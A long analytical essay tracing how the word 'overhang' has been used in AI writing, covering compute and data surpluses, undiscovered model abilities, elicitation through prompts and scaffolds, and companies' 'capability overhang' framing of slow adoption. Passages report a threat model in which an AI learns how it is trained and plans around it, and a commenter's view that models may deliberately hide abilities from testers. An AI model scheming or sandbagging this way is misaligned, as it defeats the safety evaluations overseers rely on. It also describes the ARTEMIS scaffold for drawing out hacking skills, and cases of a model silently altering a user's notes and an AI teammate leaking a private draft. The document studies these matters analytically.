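Soon after devrandom's post, developers found that models do better on hard problems if they can compute for longer before answering. This is a different use of the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the number of copies is

copies = A × K / c

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* the hardware available for inference and *c* the computation it takes to run one copy. Better methods raise *A*, and a finished training run frees chips and raises *K*. If each copy has to compute for longer to do the same work, *c* goes up and the number of copies goes down.

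Writers have mostly reserved the word "overhang" for running many copies of a model. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), Ryan Kidd describes longer computation as shrinking a "deployment overhang". OpenAI's o3 model, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle from a reasoning test. Kidd estimated that the most advanced models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, which reduced the near-term risk from large numbers of copies or very fast ones. At 1,000 times the cost, devrandom's cluster would run 1,200 copies instead of 1.2 million.

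Kidd also noted that the cost of inference was falling about tenfold a year, which would cancel out a thousandfold increase in three years, so the relief might be short. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use more compute* separates using more computation on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If a model uses ten times as much computation on a job that would take a person ten times as long, it costs no more per hour of human work replaced, and the overhang in useful labour hasn't shrunk.

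Longer computation could still be an overhang in its own right. If someone discovered that an existing model became much more capable when it computed for a week, its owners could use that ability at once on chips they already had. But people usually discuss hidden abilities like this as a capability overhang.

### From surplus to shortage

In May 2026, two years after devrandom predicted an extreme surplus, Steve Newman described a shortage in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. He used "overhang" for everything that was in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to chips designed for AI. A great deal of text was already digital. Most office work had moved to computers, where software could take it over. Newman compared this to the early 1990s, when the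 World Wide Web could spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

The surplus of hardware here is mainly the ability to make chips. Factories didn't make more for AI because nobody had a reason to want so many until ChatGPT came out. By Newman's figures, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Newman also writes that capacity doubles every seven months, but that would give less than a 200-fold increase over the same period, so growth must have been faster at first or the two figures measure different things. Either way, the surplus came into use over several years, as fast as factories could change what they made.

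By 2026 AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours after a single instruction, were using it up. Software engineers often ran many at once, and one engineer could use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user did in a year. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, began to soar, and AI companies tightened their customers' usage limits. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take more than half of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027, which would leave little capacity to shift from other products. A few weeks earlier, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported, citing the companies, that several of the leading laboratories feared they had bought too little computing power. In late 2025 people had worried that they were buying too much.

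A shortage makes it harder to start a million copies of a new model, but it doesn't refute devrandom's argument. AI Impacts' definition counts hardware that people can divert to powerful AI, whether or not it is idle. In 2026 a company that finished training an AGI would have had to take chips from paying customers or from its next training run to make room for the copies. It might well do so if the copies were worth more, and the thousandfold growth that Newman describes means there were far more chips to divert. The shortage does rule out the cheap expansion that Bostrom had in mind, in which a project rents machines that nobody else wants very much.

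Newman expected the overhang to run out over the next few years, and thought AI might then become the main source of progress by helping to design chips, producing its own training data and speeding up research.

### Data

The digital text Newman describes is a data overhang, though Newman doesn't use the term. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about experimental data and Bostrom's "content overhang", but neither writer explained when more data would build up unused and when it would help.

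Nathan Barnard extended the word in December 2022, in *AI overhangs depend on whether algorithms, compute and data are substitutes or complements*. Barnard compared AI development to a clothing workshop. If the workshop has five workers and five sewing machines, a sixth machine adds nothing, because nobody is free to operate it. Workers and machines are complements, and the extra machine is an overhang that the workshop can use as soon as it hires another worker. If a machine could do the whole job alone, it would be a substitute for a worker, and the workshop could use it without hiring anyone.

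To find out which describes language models, Barnard turned to a formula that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* its number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are constants that DeepMind estimated from experiments. With unlimited data the second term disappears, but the error can't fall below A/N^α + E without a larger model. Barnard judged from a graph that size and data are closer to complements than to substitutes. The estimated exponents are both around 0.3, which gives an elasticity of substitution of roughly 0.75. An overhang can form when the elasticity is below 1, so Barnard was right, but not by much. A developer with plenty of data and too small a model can still partly compensate by training on more of the data.

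The earliest known use of "data" in front of "overhang" for language models is in a LessWrong discussion of a 2023 review. Trent Kannegieter quotes a commenter who believed that "we are already in a data and compute overhang" and that algorithms were holding AI back. The commenter doubted that making existing language models larger would lead to AGI. Kannegieter agreed that models would need less data and compute if new algorithms solved abstract reasoning, but thought such algorithms were still "a major breakthrough or two away". The exchange is undated and the commenter didn't explain the phrase, so others may have used it earlier.

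The commenter thinks people already have the data but lack the method, so a discovery could release the surplus suddenly. By contrast, *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, says AI developers have now used most of the public text and images that built up by accident on the internet over decades. The essay argues that where AI still does badly, the data are usually private, expensive, not in digital form or missing. Better algorithms can't learn from records that a hospital won't share or that nobody has scanned. Developers would have to negotiate for such data or pay people to digitise them, one collection at a time.

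## When did "capability overhang" mean abilities hidden in a model?

Writers had used "overhang" for a surplus of hardware, money, algorithms or data, which are all inputs to making or running AI. By 2022 they were also using "capability overhang" for surplus abilities, such as those a trained model has but nobody has found yet.

### From a forum post to the press

Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022) used the phrase "capability overhang" in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, a forum post published on 12 August. They did not present it as new, so others may have used it earlier. A "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. The post describes an AI that improves steadily at various skills but lacks one skill it needs in many fields. Some new input then supplies that skill, and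 the others become much more effective at once. For example, the AI might learn how people train and use it, and start to plan with that knowledge. Because a gap in the AI's own abilities holds it back, the jump could happen even if researchers knew exactly what the AI could do.

Six days earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had described the other obstacle, people's ignorance, in a Twitter thread (Clark, 2022). He wrote that developers can't easily predict what larger models will be able to do, so each new model may have unwanted abilities that somebody has to find after training and before release. He called this "Incredibly difficult. Possibly intractable."

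In November, Clark (2022) gave the problem a name in *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter. He discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities of language models, including arithmetic, Swahili proverbs and unscrambling words. "Houston, we have a Capability Overhang problem", he wrote, and explained that "today's models are far more capable than we think". Researchers knew of these abilities only because people had built tests for them, and Clark asked about the abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

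OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later. A technology reporter writing about it soon quoted Clark and explained a capability overhang as skills latent in AI systems that researchers had not begun to investigate. The article opened with a friend of the reporter who had never formally learned to code but had used ChatGPT to write an Excel macro that saved a few hours' work.

But researchers already knew that language models could write code. The friend had only lacked an easy way to use one, and the reporter concluded that the bottleneck had always been accessibility. So the adoption sense was mixed up with the hidden-ability sense almost from the start.

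Clark was still focused on undiscovered abilities when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do. He expected people to discover its cleverest uses together over the coming months and years. He added that nobody could therefore know the full extent of its possible misuses either.

### How a model can have abilities nobody knows about

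Developers train a language model mainly to predict text, and don't start from a list of abilities they want it to have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which Clark co-wrote, points out that developers can forecast how a model's overall error will fall as they train on a larger scale, but not which specific abilities it will have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, which means that nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

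Emergent abilities create an overhang only when tests miss them. If developers could test each new model for everything, emergent abilities would still surprise them, but none would stay hidden. However, people can ask a language model to do almost anything, so every list of tests is incomplete.

GPT-3 is an example of a model with hidden abilities. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report about Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research. Amodei said OpenAI noticed during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, which nobody had anticipated. The company learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei thought a company has to give a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do.

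Testers can't easily replace those million people. Gwern wrote in *scaling hypothesis revisited* that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means having the model produce answers. Suppose only one in a thousand phrasings of a request brings out a certain ability. Testers who try 100 phrasings at random have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and those who try 1,000 still have a 37 per cent chance. If a million users each try one phrasing, about a thousand will find it.

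### Drawing the abilities out

The simplest form of elicitation is a better prompt. Long after OpenAI built GPT-3, researchers found that models often do better if they write out their reasoning before they answer. Gwern counted this and light further training among the methods that had brought "really striking gains", and thought people were still using models in "extremely dumb ways". Gwern also suggested combining extra computation with further training. A model would invent hard questions and answer each one many times, and its developers would then train it on the answers it gave most often.

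It is hard to say whether such training reveals an ability or teaches a new one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the field's open questions. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of chemistry problems, and 60 per cent after its developers train it on a hundred similar ones. It probably knew most of the chemistry already. If the same improvement took 100,000 problems, the model may have learned the chemistry from those problems, in which case the original overhang was smaller.

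Developers can also build a "scaffold", software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In *Import AI 438*, Clark (2025) announced a "cyber-AI capability overhang" based on a scaffold called ARTEMIS. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI had built it to draw out models' hacking skills. A supervising program assigns tasks to any number of sub-agents, and another part checks and sorts what they find. The researchers compared how well ARTEMIS, six existing AI agents and ten security professionals could find weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines.

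ARTEMIS clearly outperformed the other agents and could match the professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Clark concluded that today's AI systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear", and that a scaffold helps a model in roughly the way good management helps people.

The comparison with the other agents is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of them, including Anthropic's Claude Code, refused the task, so we can't tell what their models could have done. A third got stuck at an early stage and found nothing. The experiment also compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate how much a better scaffold adds to any one model.

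A more direct comparison gives the same model the same test with different scaffolds. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus solved 67 per cent of the problems with only a command line and 74 per cent with a fuller scaffold, according to a comment on LessWrong. Better elicitation thus removed about a fifth of the failures, which is useful but hardly amounts to uncovering new abilities.

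### How much is left to find?

That comment was part of an argument about *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* (2025), a LessWrong post by Gabriel, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture. Gabriel argued that companies have to choose between studying the models they have and building the next ones, and that they overwhelmingly choose to build. In Gabriel's view, a company would leave much less of an overhang if it started on a new model only when it was confident that it had got everything out of the old one.

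In the most detailed reply, a commenter estimated that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and this had already drawn out many of the easily reached abilities. The commenter thought people might get more out of a model by spending as much on computation for a task as they would pay a human to do it, or far more. That might achieve what ordinary models would do 6 to 12 months later, but the much higher cost would make it somewhat impractical.

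Another participant cited METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR had worked hard on its own scaffolds, which outperformed many commercial ones, but it gained little compared with waiting six months for companies to train their models better. The same participant was more worried about further training. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they answer, had shown that further training could bring out a large surplus of ability, and it was unclear how much remained.

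Sceptics also asked for an example of something useful that current models could do with better elicitation. A defender of the post listed methods, such as better prompts and further training, and argued that people would learn much more about how to use models in the next three years, as they had in the previous three. The sceptic who had asked wanted tasks rather than methods, and replied that models seemed to fail at difficult bugs because they weren't intelligent enough, and that a detailed prompt might help but would mean a human had done part of the thinking.

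Most of this evidence comes from programming, where companies have a strong incentive to get the most out of their models. Models may have more unused ability in other areas. After an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop, Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use tools. One commenter guessed that developers had put at least ten times as much work into the scaffold of Claude Code, which earns money, as into those for such experiments. Others thought models were simply worse at these tasks. Gabriel's argument gives a good reason to expect some overhang but no estimate of its size, and the sceptics' figures suggest that it is modest for programming.

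### Why safety tests may come out too low

Even a modest overhang can matter if a company's safety rules depend on a threshold. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50 per cent on a test of dangerous skills. Its testers measure 45 per cent, so it releases the model without the safeguards. A year later somebody builds a better scaffold and the same model scores 52 per cent. The model was already capable of passing the threshold when it was released, so the safeguards come a year late. Gabriel worried mainly that many safety plans assume this doesn't happen, and that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist.

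Testers could allow for this by setting the threshold lower. The detailed reply suggested a similar precaution, which is to assume that with better elicitation a model would do as well on messy real-world tasks as on the tasks developers trained it for. This sets a rough upper limit on the surplus. This approach works for abilities that testers have thought of, but a margin of ten points on a hacking test does not protect against a danger that no test covers. One commenter objected that a rough limit is therefore not enough when people need a high degree of assurance. The commenter also expected current elicitation methods to fail at some point as models become more advanced, perhaps gradually, and perhaps because the models deliberately hide what they can do.

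The detailed reply agreed that the danger was real in some areas. With a decent amount of effort, people might get considerably more help with biological weapons from existing models than tests suggest. The danger is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If users discover a dangerous ability, a company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

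Gabriel warned that safety researchers who study the overhang may help companies build more capable AI, because methods that get more out of old models would probably also work on newer ones.

However, testers can use the abilities they draw out of one model to anticipate those of the next. In Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Clark described how Anthropic came to develop Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. After seeing what they could get existing models to do in cybersecurity, the company's researchers concluded that the next very large model would have such abilities "sort of inherent to it, rather than ones that we need to elicit".

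### From undiscovered to unused

In Jones's 2020 post, the obstacle was also ignorance, but a company that realised how powerful a model it could build still had to buy chips and train it. An undiscovered ability of GPT-4 is already in the trained model, so if somebody publishes a prompt that reveals it, every user can try it within hours.

Most users won't use the prompt because they haven't heard of it, don't have time to try it or don't see what it could do for them. An ability can be well known to researchers and still go unused by almost everyone else. Once writers used "overhang" for a surplus in AI's outputs rather than its inputs, they could apply it to these unused abilities too. They only had to change the obstacle from ignorance of what a model can do to slow adoption.

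Both ideas appear in Clark's newsletter of December 2025, although he used the word "overhang" only for hacking. In the issue's opening essay, he described Claude Code building him a predator-prey simulation in about five minutes. A similar program had taken him several weeks a decade earlier, while he was teaching himself to code. He wrote that people with some time and curiosity can quickly shock themselves with what AI can do, while for everyone else the advances stay "mostly hidden". He also mentioned people's ability to afford powerful systems and to turn their curiosity into tasks for an AI. Testing the models more thoroughly would not remove any of these obstacles.

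By April 2026, "capability overhang" could also refer to abilities that people already knew about. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the phrase for a period in which models can already carry out complex tasks but society has not yet adapted, and compares this period to the fifteen years organisations took to catch up with the computer.

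## How did AI companies come to use it for slow adoption?

People complained that AI's abilities were underused before AI companies called this an overhang. *The GAI literacy divide increasingly opening up* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes the newsletter of Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Mollick wrote that beginners get bad answers from naive prompts, decide that the model doesn't work and so never learn to write better prompts. Most people he met also used only the free models, which were much weaker than the paid ones. He called the gap between what experienced users know AI can do and what others assume "a real and growing one", but he didn't call it an overhang in the quoted passage.

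### Scott, Nadella and Cherny

The first technology executive known to have used "overhang" for slow adoption was Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In December 2025 or shortly before, he told startup founders that they were sitting on a "gigantic capability overhang", GeekWire reported. He meant that AI systems could already do far more than most of the apps built on them. His example was ChatGPT, whose underlying model was "pretty old" at the launch. Neither Scott nor his peers had predicted that ChatGPT might become a trillion-dollar product. Scott thought the missing part was integration work, which he called "ugly-looking plumbing stuff", and he advised founders to start experimenting rather than wait for better models.

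Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, an account of a talk Scott gave in June 2026, describes "capability overhang" as his own label. AI researchers had been using the phrase in a different sense since at least 2022. Jack Clark worried then about abilities nobody had found, while Scott meant abilities nobody had built a good product around.

Scott's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred "model overhang". He used it in *Looking Ahead to 2026*, on his site sn scratchpad, for a situation in which "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it" to have an effect on the world. The post is undated, but Storyboard18 (2025) covered it on 31 December 2025 in *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026*. Nadella wanted developers to build systems that coordinate several models and give them memory, permissions and tools. He said such systems must also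 allow for the models' "jagged" edges (they do some things very well and fail at others), so he didn't put the whole problem down to users.

The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes a model overhang as abilities that people will unlock later, through new ways of prompting, further training or finding the right use. The first two draw out hidden abilities, and only the last is about adoption. Nadella's sentence fits the adoption sense better, but his phrase is vague enough to mean either.

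Anthropic's term was "product overhang". In February 2026 Boris Cherny, who works on the company's programming agent Claude Code, wrote that there is "always a feeling that the model is outpacing" what any product can offer. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code about a year earlier, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By early 2026 a newer model often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. It produced far more output than the old display could comfortably show.

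Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026), a glossary entry, also attributes the term to Cherny and gives examples from a later talk. When Anthropic released its Opus 5 model, it deleted 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, because the model now did those things without being told. The new model also translated Bun, a large piece of software for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another in 11 days, with a single prompt and some steering. Cherny thought many products were "hobbling" their models, and that people weren't giving models problems that earlier versions couldn't solve. Users can try harder problems, but they can't redesign a product that limits the model.

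### OpenAI takes up the word

OpenAI had commercial reasons to care about how people used its models. Kantrowitz (2025) interviewed Altman in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, published on 18 December, after Google's Gemini 3 had prompted a "Code Red" at the company. Altman had to answer questions about how OpenAI would pay for more than $1 trillion of infrastructure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was also arguing by then that most people still thought of AI as a chatbot or a better search engine and greatly underestimated its progress.

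In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work, shared a version of the business plan she had given staff "to address capability overhang". ChatGPT would become an assistant that remembers its users' goals and acts without being asked. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would become a "teammate" for developers. Simo expected the company that turned research into useful products to lead in AI.

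The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* pointed out that Simo and Nadella were making the same argument, which it summarized as a claim that users, not models, are the bottleneck. The summary is a little unfair to both, since most of what they proposed was work for their own engineers, but it fits much of what OpenAI published later that month.

On 18 January, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) said the world should focus on tracking the capability overhang, which it defined as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, in *Ending the Capability Overhang*, OpenAI defined it by how typical users use the tools, without mentioning value. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, gave a third version the same day in *How countries can end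 the capability overhang* (2026), describing an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else".

These gaps can move in different directions. Suppose everyone in a country uses AI equally badly. Osborne's definition gives no overhang, because nobody is ahead of anybody else, but the other two give a very large one. If an office starts generating long reports that nobody reads, it uses the tools more fully but gets no more value from them.

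### How OpenAI measured it

OpenAI used de-identified, aggregated ChatGPT data. Software sorted the messages by topic, and OpenAI said no employee read individual users' data for the study. To measure how deeply people use AI, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before answering. A model usually produces more of them for a harder question. OpenAI called the total a user's "thinking capabilities".

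The main comparison covers only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models. OpenAI ranked them by how many reasoning tokens they used in a month. The "power user", at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as the "typical user", at the median.

Power users also use almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If both ratios describe roughly the same people, power users send a little over twice as many messages as typical users. The sevenfold gap therefore reflects both more frequent use and harder or more complicated requests.

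OpenAI considered this an underestimate, because its average employee uses 15 times as much as the typical Plus subscriber, even without counting Codex. But this compares the average employee with the median subscriber. A few employees who use ChatGPT all day can raise the average a lot without changing the median, so the typical employee may use much less than 15 times as much.

OpenAI compared the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users. Subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. The gap varied by task. People in Singapore sent more than three times as many programming messages as users in a typical country, but for information and creative media the leading countries were only 46 per cent ahead.

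OpenAI also found that many customers had never tried the more advanced tools. Among people who used the business version of ChatGPT at least once a month, 19 per cent had never used data analysis, 14 per cent reasoning and 12 per cent search. These figures don't measure how often the rest used each tool, which matters more for the argument.

### Is a gap between users an overhang?

The sevenfold figure compares some users with others, not with what the models can do. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the measure is "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't capture the most that AI tools can do.

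The gap between power users and typical users is an unreliable measure of the overhang. Suppose the typical subscriber uses 100,000 reasoning tokens a month and the power user 700,000. If everyone doubles their use, the gap is still sevenfold, although they are all using more of what the models offer. If OpenAI releases a much better model and usage doesn't change, the overhang grows by OpenAI's definition, but the gap stays sevenfold. If power users cut back to 300,000, the gap falls to threefold without anybody using AI better.

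Some of the gap must also come from people's different needs. A programmer can give ChatGPT difficult work all day, while someone who wants help with letters may need very little reasoning. Both pay for Plus, and the letter-writer may already be getting everything they want from it. In most activities with no natural limit, a few people do far more than the median person, and we wouldn't usually say the others are failing to use what is available.

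Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of value. A model may produce many because it has misunderstood a vague question, and a better model may need fewer to reach the same answer. Scott warned more generally in his June talk that creating a lot of activity with AI "doesn't necessarily mean" the activity is valuable.

OpenAI's best evidence of a link between advanced use and value comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. However, workers estimated the savings themselves, and some jobs suit AI better than others. People in jobs that suit AI would probably both use the advanced features more and save more time, so the survey can't show how much a typical user would gain by copying a power user.

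One of OpenAI's individual cases is more informative. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients, set up versions of ChatGPT to draft replies to patients from national guidelines. She checks and personalises each reply, and estimates that this saves a third of her time. Her gain came from fitting the tool to a repeated task and checking the results, and may not have required many reasoning tokens.

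The comparison between countries is also hard to interpret because "per person" means per active Plus subscriber. A country with a few very keen subscribers can therefore rank above one where most people use ChatGPT a little. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use. OpenAI noted that Plus costs $20 a month, which is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually intensive users. That would explain the figures just as well as Osborne's interpretation, which is that some countries "are already using AI to solve harder problems", whatever their resources.

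OpenAI's staff also changed how they described the number as they repeated it. In the report, power users had seven times the "thinking capabilities". The essay of 18 January called this "thinking power" and said it meant seven times the computing power. By 26 January the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was writing on LinkedIn that frontier users "use seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). Token counts can support a claim about computing power, but not one about how much intelligence someone uses.

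### Who gains if the gap closes?

OpenAI's public argument was about fairness. Osborne feared that a few countries would pull further ahead while others fell behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". According to the report, the overhang would not disappear on its own, because people need both access to AI and "agency", the ability and incentive to use it in real work.

The worry is reasonable, since people who learn to use a powerful tool early may well keep their lead. But OpenAI measured differences in use and did not show that those differences had made any country richer. Its own data also fit the argument badly. They put Vietnam and Pakistan among the heaviest users of AI agents, which would mean that poorer countries aren't necessarily falling behind, unless the users measured are unrepresentative, in which case the data are of little use for judging either country.

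OpenAI's remedy was for governments to work with it, and Osborne announced new offers to them in education, health, training, cybersecurity and disaster preparedness. By then OpenAI had partnerships with 11 countries. It had put ChatGPT into every secondary school in Estonia, and said that more than 60 per cent of teachers there used ChatGPT weekly. That is some evidence that a government can raise use quickly if it wants to, though it doesn't show whether Estonian pupils learn more.

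OpenAI has a clear financial interest in greater use. According to Friar's figures, its annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts over the same period, so revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. With revenue growing in step with capacity, large building plans and a possible stock market listing, the company needs customers to use a lot more computing power. The January essay said that "every individual, business, and country" needs its own share of that power. A later OpenAI essay on its GPT-6 Astra model said that better models open up new work and cheaper computing makes that work affordable on a larger scale.

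A Plus subscriber who moves from typical use to power use needs about seven times as much computing power for reasoning but still pays $20. So OpenAI gains only if heavier use keeps people subscribed or leads them to more expensive plans, business contracts or services that charge by the token. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month.

Microsoft was under similar pressure. According to daily.dev's summary of an article in The Register, Nadella's post appeared while people were asking whether AI revenue could justify the company's spending on data centres, and while few had adopted its Copilot assistant. An executive in that position would rather hear that customers haven't yet learned to use the product than that they don't want it. The executives may still be right, but their interest in this explanation is a reason to look for independent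 evidence.

### Mollick's overhang and slow diffusion

By September 2026, Mollick had adopted the companies' term. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) defined "capability overhang" much as OpenAI's report had. Mollick does not sell an AI model, although he does have a book about working with AI.

Mollick's examples were personal projects. He had GPT-6 Astra turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game. He also asked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the Milan library of the writer Umberto Eco. The model had no floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots, and marked how certain it was of each one. Mollick thought each project would have taken people weeks. Together with his other examples, they used only a fraction of the tokens his subscription allowed,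 which is another reason not to measure achievement by the number of tokens used.

The hidden-ability sense was still in use. Mollick hadn't known that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it used Blender to make a trailer for his book. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes an earlier case, in which users of Claude Code discovered a way to produce finished programs without human help. Mollick called that a "great example of 'capability overhang'" too. An ability can be both undiscovered and unused, and he seems content to use the phrase for both.

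But Mollick explained the gap differently from OpenAI. He thought people who know a subject deeply get more out of AI because they can spot its mistakes and ask for a better version. He thought broad knowledge, taste and the initiative to start a project also helped. If he is right, giving everyone the same tools and a short course will not close the gap, because much of it comes from what people know about their own work. Three days later, Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggested that the laboratories themselves would benefit from time to reduce overhangs.

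In November Mollick turned to organisations. He thought they had trouble with AI because it is still a "single-player" technology. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no obvious way to combine the work people do in them.

This is close to an older argument about technology in general, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and the time people and institutions take to adopt those products and reorganise around them. Their best-known comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had changed the factory's layout and how people worked in it.

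OpenAI's report also opens with steam engines and semiconductors, but draws a more urgent conclusion from them. Factory owners in 1900 couldn't become much more productive just by using more electricity. They first had to invent a new kind of factory. If AI is like electricity in this way, the diffusion account explains slow adoption without an overhang, and a rapid release of productivity is unlikely. The companies' use of "overhang", by contrast, suggests that most of the value already exists and that people only have to collect it.

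By mid-2026, some executives sounded more like Narayanan and Kapoor. Scott told his June audience not to have "uniform faith" that better models would lead to fast deployment everywhere. He said he could build a new prototype without obstacles, but most software has to fit into existing systems, and writing code faster only exposes the slower steps of testing it in place, approving it and changing how people work. In January, Friar had already called deployment "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap."

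Altman went furthest, admitting in an August 2026 interview that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, according to *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but companies did not change how they buy software or organise their work just because the technology had improved. Altman himself still opened his emails one at a time, copied and pasted text and kept a to-do list, although he could have had Codex do it. A lack of access or training was probably not the reason in his case. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), which reported the same remarks, cited a survey in which 49 per cent of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. That is fast compared with most technologies, so the overhang can grow even while adoption is going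 well.

Cost is another explanation, and has little to do with habits. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America calculation that AI could transform about 20 per cent of workplace tasks, but that only 23 per cent of those, or fewer than 5 per cent of all tasks, were worth automating at current prices. Automation would cut labour costs for those tasks by 27 per cent, and labour makes up about half of all costs, so the maximum productivity gain is about 0.66 per cent. More than three quarters of the tasks that AI could transform are therefore too expensive to automate. Cheaper models would help with those tasks, but training workers wouldn't.

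### Are the models reliable enough?

People may also use AI less than they could because it works poorly for them. In response to Nadella's post, Windows Central called Microsoft's Copilot features "oft-forced, oft-useless" and said they were driving people to look for alternatives. Several readers of Simo's post had similar complaints. One had asked ChatGPT to compile notes about a novel and found that it had made the story happier without saying so. A population tired of war was now holding parades. Another said that unpredictable safety behaviour made the models unusable for real work, and would have preferred an outright refusal.

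OpenAI disputed this by citing results on GDPval, its own set of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2, its leading model at the time, completed about 70 per cent of them to the standard of an industry expert. That is strong evidence that the models were not useless. But a worker also has to find out which 30 per cent fell short. If a job requires three such tasks in a row, and failures are independent, the model completes all three to that standard only about a third of the time.

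The differences between users offer a better reply. Plus subscribers have access to the same models, and some evidently find them valuable enough to use very heavily. Mollick's trap explains how others could give up too soon, since someone who prompts badly will see more failures than someone who prompts well. But the heavy users may also do different work. Friar described them as "going deep on coding", and Scott pointed out that AI improves especially fast at programming because it gets quick feedback on whether the code works. In particle physics, where an experiment needs expensive equipment and months of skilled labour, a model can suggest an idea but can't easily test it.

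The objection has also lost some force as models have improved. OpenAI wrote in January that models could reliably complete tasks that take an expert more than 30 minutes, up from about one minute in 2022. In September Mollick wrote that the newest models could reliably do weeks of human work if someone guides them properly.

That condition is harder to meet in a group. Mollick described a study in which Google researchers gave more than 20 real teams an AI teammate for five months. It did a lot of useful work. But when someone casually asked about a poster's progress, it shared the unfinished draft, which the owner wanted to keep private for now. It also kept bothering senior people with minor problems. More enthusiastic users wouldn't have prevented this, because the model misjudged who should see or decide what.

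The thread in which Cherny wrote about product overhang illustrates how the two explanations fit together. He posted as bcherny in *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, a discussion among programmers who already used the product heavily. Anthropic had changed the display to show how many files the model was reading instead of their names. Cherny presented this as a way to keep up with a model that now did much more on its own. Many programmers wanted the names back because they used them to notice when the model was looking in the wrong place and stop it early. One, who relies on a screen reader, wrote that the change had taken away "the ability to trust the tool". Cherny agreed that the company might hide more as models improved, but didn't think "we're there yet".

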